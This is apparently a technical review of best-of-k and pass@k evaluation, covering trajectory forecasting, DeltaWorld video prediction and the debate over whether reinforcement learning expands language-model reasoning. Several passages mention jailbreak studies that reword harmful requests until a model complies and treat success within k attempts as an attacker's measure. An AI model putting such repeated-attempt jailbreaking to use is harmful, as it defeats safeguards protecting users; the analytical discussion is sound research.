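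Here $\ell_j$ is the error of output j. If two outputs have errors of 1 and 3, their shares are 55% and 45% at T = 10, but 98% and 2% at T = 0.5. Training starts at a high temperature, so all outputs move towards the average outcome, and they separate as the temperature falls. Xu and colleagues saw sudden drops in error as it fell, which they attribute to changes in the number of distinct outputs.

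They tested this on MTR, a model that forecasts vehicle paths. The standard version trains with 64 outputs and then selects six that are not too close together. These are the results on Argoverse 2 with six paths:

| Training | Outputs in training | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate | Brier-minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 6 | 1.36 | 3.08 | 56% | 3.34 |
| Plain loss, then selection | 64 | 0.85 | 1.68 | 30% | 2.12 |
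| Annealed loss | 6 | 0.77 | 1.46 | 19% | 2.08 |

The plain loss performs poorly with six outputs, and annealing more than halves the endpoint error. An older variant, which corrects the closest few outputs and reduces their number during training, reaches a minFDE of 1.49, so most of the gain comes from spreading the correction over several outputs early in training and little from the exact formula. On another model, Wayformer, annealing only lowered minFDE from 1.57 to 1.53. The cooling schedule matters a great deal, and when the temperature fell linearly, MTR's minADE was 1.58, worse than with the plain loss. Xu and colleagues chose the settings by grid search, and their plots of the search use the same validation data as the results, which may make the annealed loss look slightly better than it is.

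The probability penalty in the last column of the table (Brier-minFDE minus minFDE) rises from 0.26 to 0.44 to 0.62 down the table. The last value is close to the 0.69 that six equally likely paths would give. The rise does not necessarily mean that the probabilities are worse, since the most accurate output is easy to guess when it is always one of the same one or two. But the better coverage comes with almost no information about which path to expect.

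The temperature ends near zero, where the annealed loss approaches the ordinary winner-takes-all loss. Annealing therefore makes the optimum of the best-of-k loss easier to reach without changing that optimum. *Compote* (2026), which trains a recommendation system with an annealed loss, notes that existing work on annealing does not address how to combine the outputs into one prediction afterwards.

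### Why a better score may not mean a better model

Best-of-k evaluation gives a deterministic model one attempt and a generative model k, which is why the averaged path and the honest forecast tie at k = 1 in the junction table but not at k = 6. Adding noise to the deterministic output, as in the noisy baselines for pedestrians, gives both models k attempts. Averaging the generative model's samples into one prediction gives both models one attempt, but it tests a different property, whether the samples are centred in the right place.

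A model trained on the test metric has an advantage that is unrelated to the quality of its distribution. The 61% forecast beats the honest one at k = 6 by a factor of six, and in the pose study, noise tuned for the score beat noise tuned for likelihood on the same network. Using the test metric to decide when to stop training can have a milder version of the same effect. Xu and colleagues, for example, trained all their models until minFDE stopped improving. In their video study, Lee, Zhang and colleagues measured similarity using the features of VGG, an image classification network. They kept this measure out of training because a model trained on it could score well by exploiting its flaws.

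A model that does better than another at one k can also do worse at a different k. Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, ran four published models inside a self-driving car's software, using four and a quarter hours of sensor recordings from Tartu, Estonia. The models predicted the next 4.8 seconds of each pedestrian's movement from the previous 3.2 seconds. The error measure is like minADE but is recalculated as each new position comes in.

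| Model | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.605 | 1.605 | 1.605 |
| PECNet | 1.749 | 1.637 | 1.564 |
| SGNet | 1.845 | 1.390 | 1.297 |
| GATraj | 1.871 | 1.133 | 0.918 |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.587 | 1.909 | – |

The errors are in metres. PECNet, SGNet and GATraj finish in that order at k = 1 and in exactly the opposite order at k = 5 and k = 10. The constant velocity model beats all four learned models at k = 1 and comes last among those with a score at k = 10. (MUSE-VAE could not produce ten paths within the 0.4 seconds available.)

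Other differences between the models may affect the size of these gaps. PECNet and MUSE-VAE were trained on one pedestrian dataset and GATraj and SGNet on another. None were trained on the Tartu recordings, and their input paths contained errors from the car's detection system. GATraj and MUSE-VAE assign probabilities to their paths, so their k most probable paths were used, while the k paths from PECNet and SGNet were picked at random. None of this explains the reversal for GATraj, whose single path was its most probable. A planner that acts on one path would do better with PECNet or no learned model, while one that can use ten would do better with GATraj.

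### The DeltaWorld case

*A Frame is Worth One Token* (Kerssies, Berton and colleagues, April 2026), the DeltaWorld paper, reports the effect of adding the best-of-k training loss to a deterministic model. The deterministic model is the paper's own version of DINO-world, which predicts future video as features, the internal representation that a pretrained image network gives to each frame. A small fixed classifier turns the predicted features into a segmentation, a map that labels each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the score is the overlap between the segmentation predicted about 0.6 seconds ahead and the true regions, averaged over classes, where 100 is perfect.

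The model was made generative by giving it K random inputs, each of which produces a different future, and correcting only the future closest to the truth. The score rose from 45.4 for the single prediction to 46.8 for the best of 20 samples, but fell to 31.1 for the averaged prediction, called the "mean". Many samples were degenerate, such as a frame in which every pixel had the same label.

Kerssies and colleagues compute the "mean" score by averaging the features of all 20 samples and making one segmentation from the result, so it differs from the average score of a single sample. A single sample's expected squared error includes the variance of the samples, as *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) notes. Averaging 20 independent samples leaves only a twentieth of that variance, so the "mean" score mostly tests where the samples are centred. It can reveal a forecast centred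 in the wrong place, but it barely detects one that is too wide or too narrow around the right centre. It is also a poor measure of the quality of one random sample, which is what many users would get.

If the samples had come from the true distribution, their average should have been about as good as the deterministic prediction. Instead, the average scored 31.1, worse than the 37.9 scored by copying the last observed frame. So the added loss slightly improved the model's best sample but made its distribution much worse.

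Kerssies and colleagues fixed most of this with two further changes. They first compressed each frame's features into a single token, a list of 768 numbers, and then compressed only the change from the previous frame. The final version is called DeltaWorld.

| Version | Best of 20 | Averaged prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the last frame | – | 37.9 | – |
| Deterministic | – | 45.4 | – |
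| Deterministic, predicting changes | – | 46.9 | – |
| Best-of-k loss | 46.8 | 31.1 | 15.7 |
| Best-of-k loss, one token per frame | 42.7 | 35.5 | 7.2 |
| Best-of-k loss, one token per change (DeltaWorld) | 48.7 | 45.5 | 3.2 |

For the models without samples, the middle column gives their one prediction. Kerssies and colleagues think the average recovered because a model that predicts changes keeps the previous frame by default, so a bad sample looks like the present rather than nonsense. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the earlier finding that copying is a strong baseline for video.

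The third row, from the paper's appendix, is the right comparison for DeltaWorld, because predicting changes also improved the deterministic model, from 45.4 to 46.9. DeltaWorld's best of 20 samples therefore scores 1.8 points higher than a single prediction from a comparable model, rather than the 3.3 points higher in the main comparison. Its average sample scores 1.4 points lower. The deterministic model that predicts changes also scores 0.1 points more with one attempt than the first generative version does with 20.

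### Whether a wide gap shows useful diversity

The main experiments use larger images, longer training and K = 256 instead of 16. They compare DeltaWorld with Cosmos, a much larger video generator. Cosmos produces images, which the evaluators convert back to features. On Cityscapes at 0.6 seconds, the best of 20 samples scores 55.4 for DeltaWorld and 53.3 for the larger version of Cosmos, while the averaged predictions score 51.3 and 51.2. The gap between the best and averaged scores is larger for DeltaWorld in every test, which Kerssies and colleagues interpret as a sign of "more meaningful sample diversity".

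The paper's own ablation contradicts the general rule, showing that the gap can widen when most samples get worse, as long as a few are good. The gap was 15.7 points when many samples were degenerate, and it shrank to 7.2 and then 3.2 as the samples improved. On VSPW, a more varied set of videos, it shrank from 7.6 to 5.4 to 2.4.

Kerssies and colleagues partly anticipate this objection when they say that a strong best score without a strong mean may be a sign of noise. DeltaWorld's averaged prediction is about as good as Cosmos's or better in nearly every test, which rules out the kind of collapse seen in the first version. The scores are evidence that DeltaWorld's samples are more spread out around a similar centre. Neither score can show whether that is the right amount of spread, so Cosmos might have too little or DeltaWorld too much.

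The best-of-20 comparison also favours DeltaWorld because it resembles DeltaWorld's training. The training loss picks the closest of 256 candidates in a compressed form of the same features used to pick the closest of 20 in the evaluation, while Cosmos was trained to reproduce video. This would help explain why DeltaWorld leads by 2.1 points on the best sample but only 0.1 on the average. At 0.2 seconds, however, DeltaWorld's average leads by 7.9 points, and that lead doesn't come from best-of-k selection. Cosmos is only slightly better there than copying the last frame, so it probably loses a lot of accuracy when its images are converted to features.

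In that test, Cosmos's best score is lower than its averaged score, 55.3 against 56.0. This can happen because the evaluators pick the sample whose features are closest to the true ones and then score its segmentation, and the closest sample may not have the best segmentation. They also pick separately for the left and right halves of each frame, so 20 samples allow 400 combinations.

Training with more candidates (a larger K) widens the gap between the best score and the averaged score. Kerssies and colleagues found that, for any evaluation with more than one sample, the best score generally kept rising with K and did not level off. The averaged score fell modestly and was stable beyond K = 64. They take this to mean that diversity does not reduce average quality. Because the size of the gap depends on K, comparing gaps between models partly compares the values of K they were trained with.

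They acknowledge that, unlike diffusion, the best-of-k loss has no explicit link to the data distribution, and there is "no guarantee" that the sampled futures match the true probabilities. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) show what this means for users in *DeltaWAM*, a robot controller built on DeltaWorld. They describe the quality of the samples other than the closest one as "unstable". To train the part that chooses the robot's actions, they drew eight futures. Half the time they showed it the one closest to what really happened, and the rest of the time they showed it one of the eight at random.

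In use, the robot samples only one future, so there is no selection among several. It still completed 92.8% of tasks on a standard simulated benchmark, and its success rate fell to zero without a predicted future, so the samples are good enough to act on. The controller had learned to rely on futures that were better, on average, than those it would get in use. Jiang and colleagues accepted this mismatch because uniform sampling would have exposed the controller to too many poor futures.

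### When raters and metrics disagreed

Different training objectives had already produced conflicting rankings in video prediction by 2018. Lee, Zhang and colleagues trained one network in three ways, with a variational loss, with an adversarial loss, and with both (SAVP). They compared these with two earlier variational models, SVG and SV2P, the model that introduced best-of-100 scoring to video. Twenty-five people made 1,000 judgements per method, each time trying to spot the generated video in a pair with a real one. To measure accuracy, the researchers drew 100 samples per clip and kept the best.

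On footage of a robot arm pushing objects, the winner depended on the measure:

- Human raters were fooled most often by the purely adversarial model, with SAVP about halfway between it and the purely variational one.
- SV2P did best on pixel error (peak signal-to-noise ratio), although its videos were blurry and unrealistic.
- The variational model and SVG did best on VGG similarity, which is closer to human judgement than pixel error is. The purely adversarial model did clearly worse.

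Blurred predictions score well on pixel error, even when only the best of 100 samples counts, because a blurred image is never very wrong anywhere. The adversarial model made sharp videos, but they were so similar to one another that extra samples did little to improve its score. Raters could not notice this similarity because they saw one video at a time, so a model that always produced the same convincing video would fool them just as often.

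Lee, Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial losses contribute most to realism, that variational losses contribute most to diversity, and that combining them was best. Later work weakened the case for needing both. In *High Fidelity Video Prediction with Large Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, Villegas, Pathak and colleagues (2019) replaced SVG's squared error with absolute error, made some changes to its layers and trained much larger versions without an adversarial loss. Raters preferred the largest version to the smallest in 68.8% of robot videos, 95.8% of videos of people and 99.3% of driving videos. The large model's predictions stayed sharp where the small one's blurred, so much of the blur that people had blamed on the variational objective came from small networks. These results show that sharp video doesn't require an adversarial loss, but such a loss may still help,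 since Villegas and colleagues did not compare their model with SAVP in these tests.

Their study has the same comparison problems as the older one. They showed raters the best of 100 samples, chosen by similarity to the true video, so the preferences are for videos that a user could not have picked out. On the videos of people, copying the last frame beat every model on all the frame-by-frame measures, because most of each image is background that never moves. On driving footage, their deterministic network beat the stochastic one, 1,159 against 1,217, on a measure of how closely the full set of 100 samples matched the real videos (lower is better). They suggest that car movement is mostly predictable, which leaves little for random sampling to add.

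Since these two studies, video generators have moved to diffusion and to models that predict a video token by token, and few researchers would choose between the 2018 objectives today. But the disagreement between measures did not depend on those particular networks, and DeltaWorld's two scores show a similar disagreement in 2026.

### What the score can still test

Lee, Zhang and colleagues also gave a fair defence of best-of-k scoring. With only samples and one recorded future per clip, an evaluator can check whether any of k samples came close to that future, but not how much probability the model assigned to it. Since the recorded future was possible, a model whose samples never come close to such futures is missing some possible outcomes, whatever its training objective.

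DeltaWorld scores higher than the deterministic model on this test. On Cityscapes at 0.6 seconds, copying the last frame scores 39.6 and the true future features score 70.5. The deterministic model closes a third of that gap, and the best of 20 DeltaWorld samples closes half. Any model would gain some of this advantage from having 20 attempts. The paper's baselines include a plain copy of the last frame but not a copy with noise added, so it is unknown how much of the advantage comes from good prediction.

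Best-of-k comparisons are therefore easier to trust between versions of one model with the same objective and the same k. The score is also more informative about a model that was not trained on it, since such a model gets close to the recorded future only as a by-product of learning something else. Examining the other samples as well as the closest one can show more about a model without generating any more. Lee, Zhang and colleagues showed a random sample and the sample furthest from the truth next to the best one, and for SAVP even the furthest looked realistic. The first version of DeltaWorld, which produced frames of a single label, would have failed that check.

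## The pass-or-fail version for language models

For language models, the best-of-k score becomes pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task passes a check. It first became common for code, where unit tests check each attempt, and researchers now also use it for mathematics, factual questions and agents that use tools.

### One task, many attempts

If each attempt at a task passes with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

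$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a task in 10% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 10%, a pass@10 of 65% and a pass@100 of 99.997%. A benchmark's score is the average of pass@k over its tasks.

Nobody knows p, so an evaluator makes n attempts and counts the passes, c. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p is the same as picking k of the n attempts with replacement, so, as with best-of-k curves, the result is too low on average. Making only k attempts and recording whether any passed is unbiased but noisy, because each task then contributes just a 0 or a 1. The standard estimator uses all n attempts. It is the unbiased one described earlier for best-of-k curves, with an error of 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure:

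$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. With two passes in ten attempts and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible sets contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting 2/10 into the formula would have given 67%.

The estimator's advantage disappears as k approaches n. At k = n, a task counts as solved if at least one of its n attempts passed. Published curves often run to k = n, so their right-hand ends, which matter most in the dispute described below, are also the noisiest.

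### Why the average follows a power law

On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. If each attempt succeeds half the time, that chance is about one in a million after 20 attempts. Benchmark averages improve much more slowly. In 2024, two groups found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls roughly as a·k^(−b), where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. One group had models attempt mathematics problems many times, and the other kept rewording harmful requests until a model complied. Once most tasks are solved, the negative logarithm is close to the share of tasks still unsolved.

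Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They reanalyzed both datasets, 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts, and confirmed that the curve for each task is exponential. The power law comes from mixing tasks with different success rates.

If the success rates in a benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 4.8% after 20 attempts. Nearly all of these tasks have a very low success rate. If every task instead had the average success rate of 0.5, about one in a million would remain unsolved after 20 attempts.

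The same reasoning works for other mixtures. After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the tasks with p far above 1/k and has probably not solved those with p far below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of tasks with p below 1/k. If the density of success rates near zero is C·p^(b−1), this share is proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved the exact version for large k:

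$$-\log(\text{average pass@}k) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where Γ is the gamma function. They also proved the converse, under mild conditions. If the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density of success rates must behave like p^(b−1) near zero. The exponent thus describes how many very hard tasks the benchmark contains for that model, whereas in the growth law for distances it depends on the number of dimensions. Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts if b = 1 and 16 times as many if b = 0.25.

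One model in the jailbreaking data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law, and the theorem explains why. Every prompt worked on it within the allowed attempts, so there was no tail of very low success rates, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law predicts.

The theorem also gives a more efficient way to forecast pass@k at large k, by fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculating the rest of the curve from it. On synthetic data, the error in the exponent was about a tenth of that from fitting the curve directly. The forecast is weakest for tasks with no passes. A task with success rate p = 1/n yields no passes in n attempts 37% of the time, and its results then look the same as those of a task the model can never solve. If some tasks are impossible for the model, the curve levels off below 100% and the forecast is too high.

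### Crossing curves and lucky guesses

Suppose model A always solves 40% of the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while model B has a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt. A's pass@k is 40% for any k. B's is 10% at k = 1 and 34% at k = 4, overtakes A's at k = 5 with 41%, and reaches 88% at k = 20.

Guessing can produce a curve like B's. Answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random on each attempt passes 6% of the problems within 64 attempts, 23% within 256 and 64% within 1,024. Some published curves for AIME go up to k = 1,024.

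The problem is worse when there are fewer possible answers. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values in the test set. The untrained model's pass@k reached 100% at 8,192 attempts, but guessing at random among the 30 answers would pass 99% of the problems within 136 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also warns that large sampling budgets can produce accidental correct answers on tasks with few possible answers.

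The chance that the checker accepts at least one wrong answer grows with k in the same way. If a wrong program has a 1% chance of passing an incomplete set of tests, the chance that at least one of 100 wrong programs passes is 63%.

### Base models catch up with trained ones

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers often improve it through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to each training problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions that passed more likely. This greatly increases the model's success rate on a single attempt. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether it also lets a model solve problems it could not solve before, and much of the evidence on both sides consists of pass@k scores.

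In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a model with new abilities should solve more problems than its predecessor even when both get many attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the predecessor should catch up. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, code and problems with images. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Both versions of each model got the same prompt without worked examples and made up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

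The trained models were ahead at k = 1. With tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training on competition mathematics, with these results in percent:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, held-out problems | pass@256, held-out problems |
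|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the held-out problems, training nearly tripled pass@1 but lowered pass@256 by 5.2 points, or about 43 of 821 problems. The decline depends on how long training runs. In a comparison of six training algorithms on the same problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0 to 69.7, and three of the six scored slightly above the base model. The evidence that training fails to improve pass@k at large k is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers it.

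Two models could have similar averages but solve different problems, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

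A random guesser with 1,024 attempts would also solve about 19 of 30 AIME problems, so these counts prove little without a check on the reasoning. Yue and colleagues made several:

- They read every solution that reached the right answer on the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.
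- They removed AIME problems that looked guessable, meaning that the base model occasionally got them right when it answered without any reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 problems had the same pattern. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case.
- They included code, where passing all the tests by chance is nearly impossible, and found the same trend.

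Together these checks make it unlikely that luck explains the main result, although the AIME check used very few problems. The method can also detect a new ability. After distillation, in which a small model learned from solutions written by a stronger one, the small model's whole pass@k curve was well above the base model's.

Yue and colleagues went further and argued that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base model's distribution. Their evidence was that the base model gave a high average probability per word to solutions written by the trained model. They measured this on only 16 solutions to each of two problems, which is weak evidence for such a general claim.

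Other work has found the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) collected 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, always choosing the most likely next word, got wrong before training and right afterwards. When sampling randomly, the untrained model solved 23.5% of them on average in one attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which tested factual recall, trained models were well ahead for k up to 64, but their lead had narrowed by k = 256.

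This design supports the claim that, for these models and training methods, the base model could already solve most of what the trained model can solve if it had a few hundred attempts. It does not establish that reinforcement learning can never add abilities, and Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration or interaction over several turns might add them. The gains can still be important, because raising a problem's success rate from 1% to 90% hardly changes pass@1,024 but makes a large difference to a user who makes one attempt.

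### Replies about reasoning, model size and subject

One reply is that large-k scores count right answers that come from wrong reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). This metric counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. Another language model judges the reasoning several times, and the paper reports results under lenient, strict and majority rules. The researchers tested a 32-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks. When they inspected responses by hand, they found that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning.

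This finding is compatible with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who asked whether each solved problem had at least one sound solution. It usually did, but a base model can pass that test even if most of its correct answers come from flawed reasoning. CoT-Pass@K also depends on a judge whose mistakes accumulate with k, like any other checker's.

Whether the curves cross also depends on model size and subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 92,000 problems from six domains. On AIME, the curves of the smaller model and its base model crossed at k = 64, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The larger trained model stayed ahead of its base model throughout.

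On zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to combine many clues about who lives where, both trained models could solve puzzles that their base models could not. Cheng and colleagues think this is because such puzzles are rarer than mathematics in the text that base models learn from. Their smaller model, which was trained on the puzzles, scored 39%, while three other models of the same size, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or science, scored 1% or less. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to add more on tasks that appear less often in the base model's training text.

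Settings that control how random the output is also change the curves. Cheng and colleagues improved the trained model's pass@k at large k by making its sampling more random. Yue and colleagues had earlier raised the trained model's randomness to match the base model's, and the trained model still fell behind. Loss of variety probably explains only part of the effect, but any comparison at large k should report these settings.

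The order of training may matter as well. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The paper hypothesizes that the worked solutions had left the model little to discover.

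### Training at the edge of what a model can solve

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a solution that the model produces during training. If the model solves a problem 0.1% of the time and writes eight solutions per training step, all eight fail in 99.2% of steps. Common training methods compare each solution's reward with the group's average, so the model learns nothing about the problem when every solution in the group fails.

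Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, use this reasoning to choose how a model should generate its answers during training. They studied diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of an answer in any order. At k = 1, free order often did as well as left-to-right order or better. But with 1,024 attempts on a benchmark of short programs, the model solved 21.3% of the problems only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order. They therefore trained the model with left-to-right order. Here pass@k estimates how many problems the model can learn from in training, a more modest use than measuring its ability.

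Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to move the boundary itself. In June 2026 they reported a method with three stages, which they ran three times:

1. Make 256 attempts at each training problem to find out which ones the model solves rarely or never.
2. Train the model briefly on solutions written by a teacher for 20 problems near that boundary, half of them unsolved.
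3. Continue with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems chosen for their difficulty.

Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, reinforcement learning combined with a teacher's solutions raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This supports the claim that training with reinforcement learning as one component can extend what a model solves within 256 attempts. It does not show that reinforcement learning alone can do so, because the teacher's solutions are a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to raise the whole pass@k curve.

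The average for ordinary reinforcement learning also hides large differences between models. The training raised pass@256 by 14 points on average for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by 15 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some baselines are suspiciously weak. The untrained Qwen3-8B solved only 12% of the 2025 AIME problems within 256 attempts, while random guessing would solve 23%. A score below chance suggests that many attempts gave no valid answer, perhaps because they ended too early or used the wrong format. Part of the gain on such models may come from learning to finish an answer.

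### Agents that act over several turns

An agent that uses tools is limited by the number of turns it can take in each attempt, as well as by the number of attempts. Some questions need at least two searches because the second depends on what the first one found, and extra one-search attempts can't make up for that. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore defined PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each can last up to T turns.

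Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that require looking up facts, and tested it on 100 new questions that need two linked searches. With one attempt, the trained model was slightly behind its base model, 33.5% against 36.3%. It overtook the base model near k = 4, and at k = 64 it had solved 81 questions and the base model 77. They take the widening gap as evidence that reinforcement learning added abilities, since it is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw.

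The evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and it missed one that the base model solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Each model had 64 attempts per question, and k = 64 is the noisy end of the curve because one lucky attempt counts as a solution. A question with a 1% success rate has a 47% chance of being solved in 64 attempts, so one model could easily solve it while the other missed it. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, each model solved three that the other missed.

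A second comparison gives stronger evidence. A third model, trained on expert solutions to the same 200 training questions, solved only 73 of the test questions. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the third model missed and missed one that the third model solved, a split that chance would produce about 2% of the time. This supports the claim that, on the same data, learning from its own attempts gave the agent broader coverage than imitating experts. It does not show that the base model would have failed the newly solved questions "at any sampling budget", as Zhai and colleagues put it. Their own analysis found that training mostly shifted probability among search strategies that the base model already used.

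In a later, larger comparison, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026) tested trained agents and their base models on four interactive tasks, including programming and database queries. The trained agents stayed ahead as k increased, but their lead shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when k was fixed at 8 and only a few turns were allowed.

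They then compared single actions from identical situations. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in the programming task and 42.8% in a small grid game. After an inserted mistake, it chose the better action in 67.3% and 65.7% of situations, respectively. The training seems to have taught these agents to recover from errors, which takes extra turns, more than to choose better at each step.

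Their probability measurements also bear on the claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning. The base model assigned the trained agent's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own, but small differences multiply over a long run. For the trained agent's successful runs, the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's reached about 228. A run can therefore have a high average probability per word under the base model even when the base model has a negligible chance of ever producing the whole run.

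*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated. The results are consistent with each other if the answer depends on the task. Base models tend to catch up on short mathematics problems of a kind they have seen often, while trained models tend to keep their lead on unfamiliar puzzles and tasks with many steps.

### When a user can have the best of k

Yue and colleagues state that they use pass@k to investigate the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical usefulness. It also measures usefulness if the user can run the checker. Someone who wants a formal proof can generate 100 attempts, test each one with proof-checking software, and keep whichever passes. The user's success rate is then pass@100.

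The user usually needs fewer than k attempts, because they can stop at the first pass. The expected number of attempts is pass@k divided by p, which is 8.8 for a task with p = 0.1 and a limit of 20 attempts. Model B, which solves every task 10% of the time, is then more useful than model A, which solves 40% of tasks every time, provided that the extra attempts take little time and money. People who try to get harmful answers out of a model can also see when an attempt has worked, so success within k attempts is a realistic measure of what they can achieve.

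Most mathematics benchmarks check the final answer against a known solution, so this is oracle selection again and pass@k is only an upper bound. The user needs some other way to choose, such as taking the most common answer. With many attempts from model B, this works if each wrong answer appears less than 10% of the time but fails if one wrong answer appears 20% of the time, even though pass@k is the same in both cases.

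Code is an intermediate case, because benchmarks judge programs with tests that a user may not have, and a user's own tests may let more wrong programs through. An agent may also get no second attempt at some actions, such as the financial and database operations that Zhu and colleagues mention.

### When every attempt has to succeed

Someone who relies on a model for the same job every day cares about the chance that all k attempts succeed, which for one task is p^k. Some papers write it as pass^k. At p = 0.9, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 99.999999%, but the chance that all eight succeed is 43%. With c passes in n attempts, the unbiased estimate is

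$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Model A scores higher than model B at every k when the measure is the chance that all k attempts succeed. A stays at 40%, while B falls from 10% at k = 1 to 1% at k = 2 and 0.001% at k = 5. As k grows, pass@k depends more on how many tasks have a success rate near 0, and the chance that all attempts succeed depends more on how many have a rate near 1.

Newer measures set a minimum success rate for each task. Dragoi and colleagues proposed Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which at least a proportion τ of attempts succeed. At τ = 0.2, model A covers 40% of tasks and model B covers none. At τ = 0.05, B covers them all. They proved that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

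$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

At k = 1 every threshold has equal weight. At k = 100, half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.7%, which is why a large-k score is a poor measure of reliability. The same argument gives the chance that all k attempts succeed, with τ^(k−1) in place of (1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 8, half the weight then falls on thresholds above 92%.

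Dragoi and colleagues tested a base model with 7 billion parameters and versions of it trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms. These are some of their results, in percent, averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems:

| Model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
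| GSPO | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

GRPO and GSPO are almost equal at pass@1, but GRPO solves more problems at least occasionally, and GSPO solves more of them reliably. The base model solves hardly anything reliably. On a harder version of the probability problems with few possible answers, the base model beat the trained models at large k and at success-rate thresholds below 1%, but its score fell sharply at a threshold of 2.5%. A random guess among 30 answers succeeds 3.3% of the time, so the base model led only at success rates that guessing alone could produce.

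G-Pass@k, a related measure from 2024, is the probability that at least a chosen share of k attempts will pass. With a share of 100%, it is the probability that all k pass. Dragoi and colleagues also mention maj@k, which counts a problem as solved if more than half the attempts are correct, and they treat it as Cover@τ with a threshold of 0.5.

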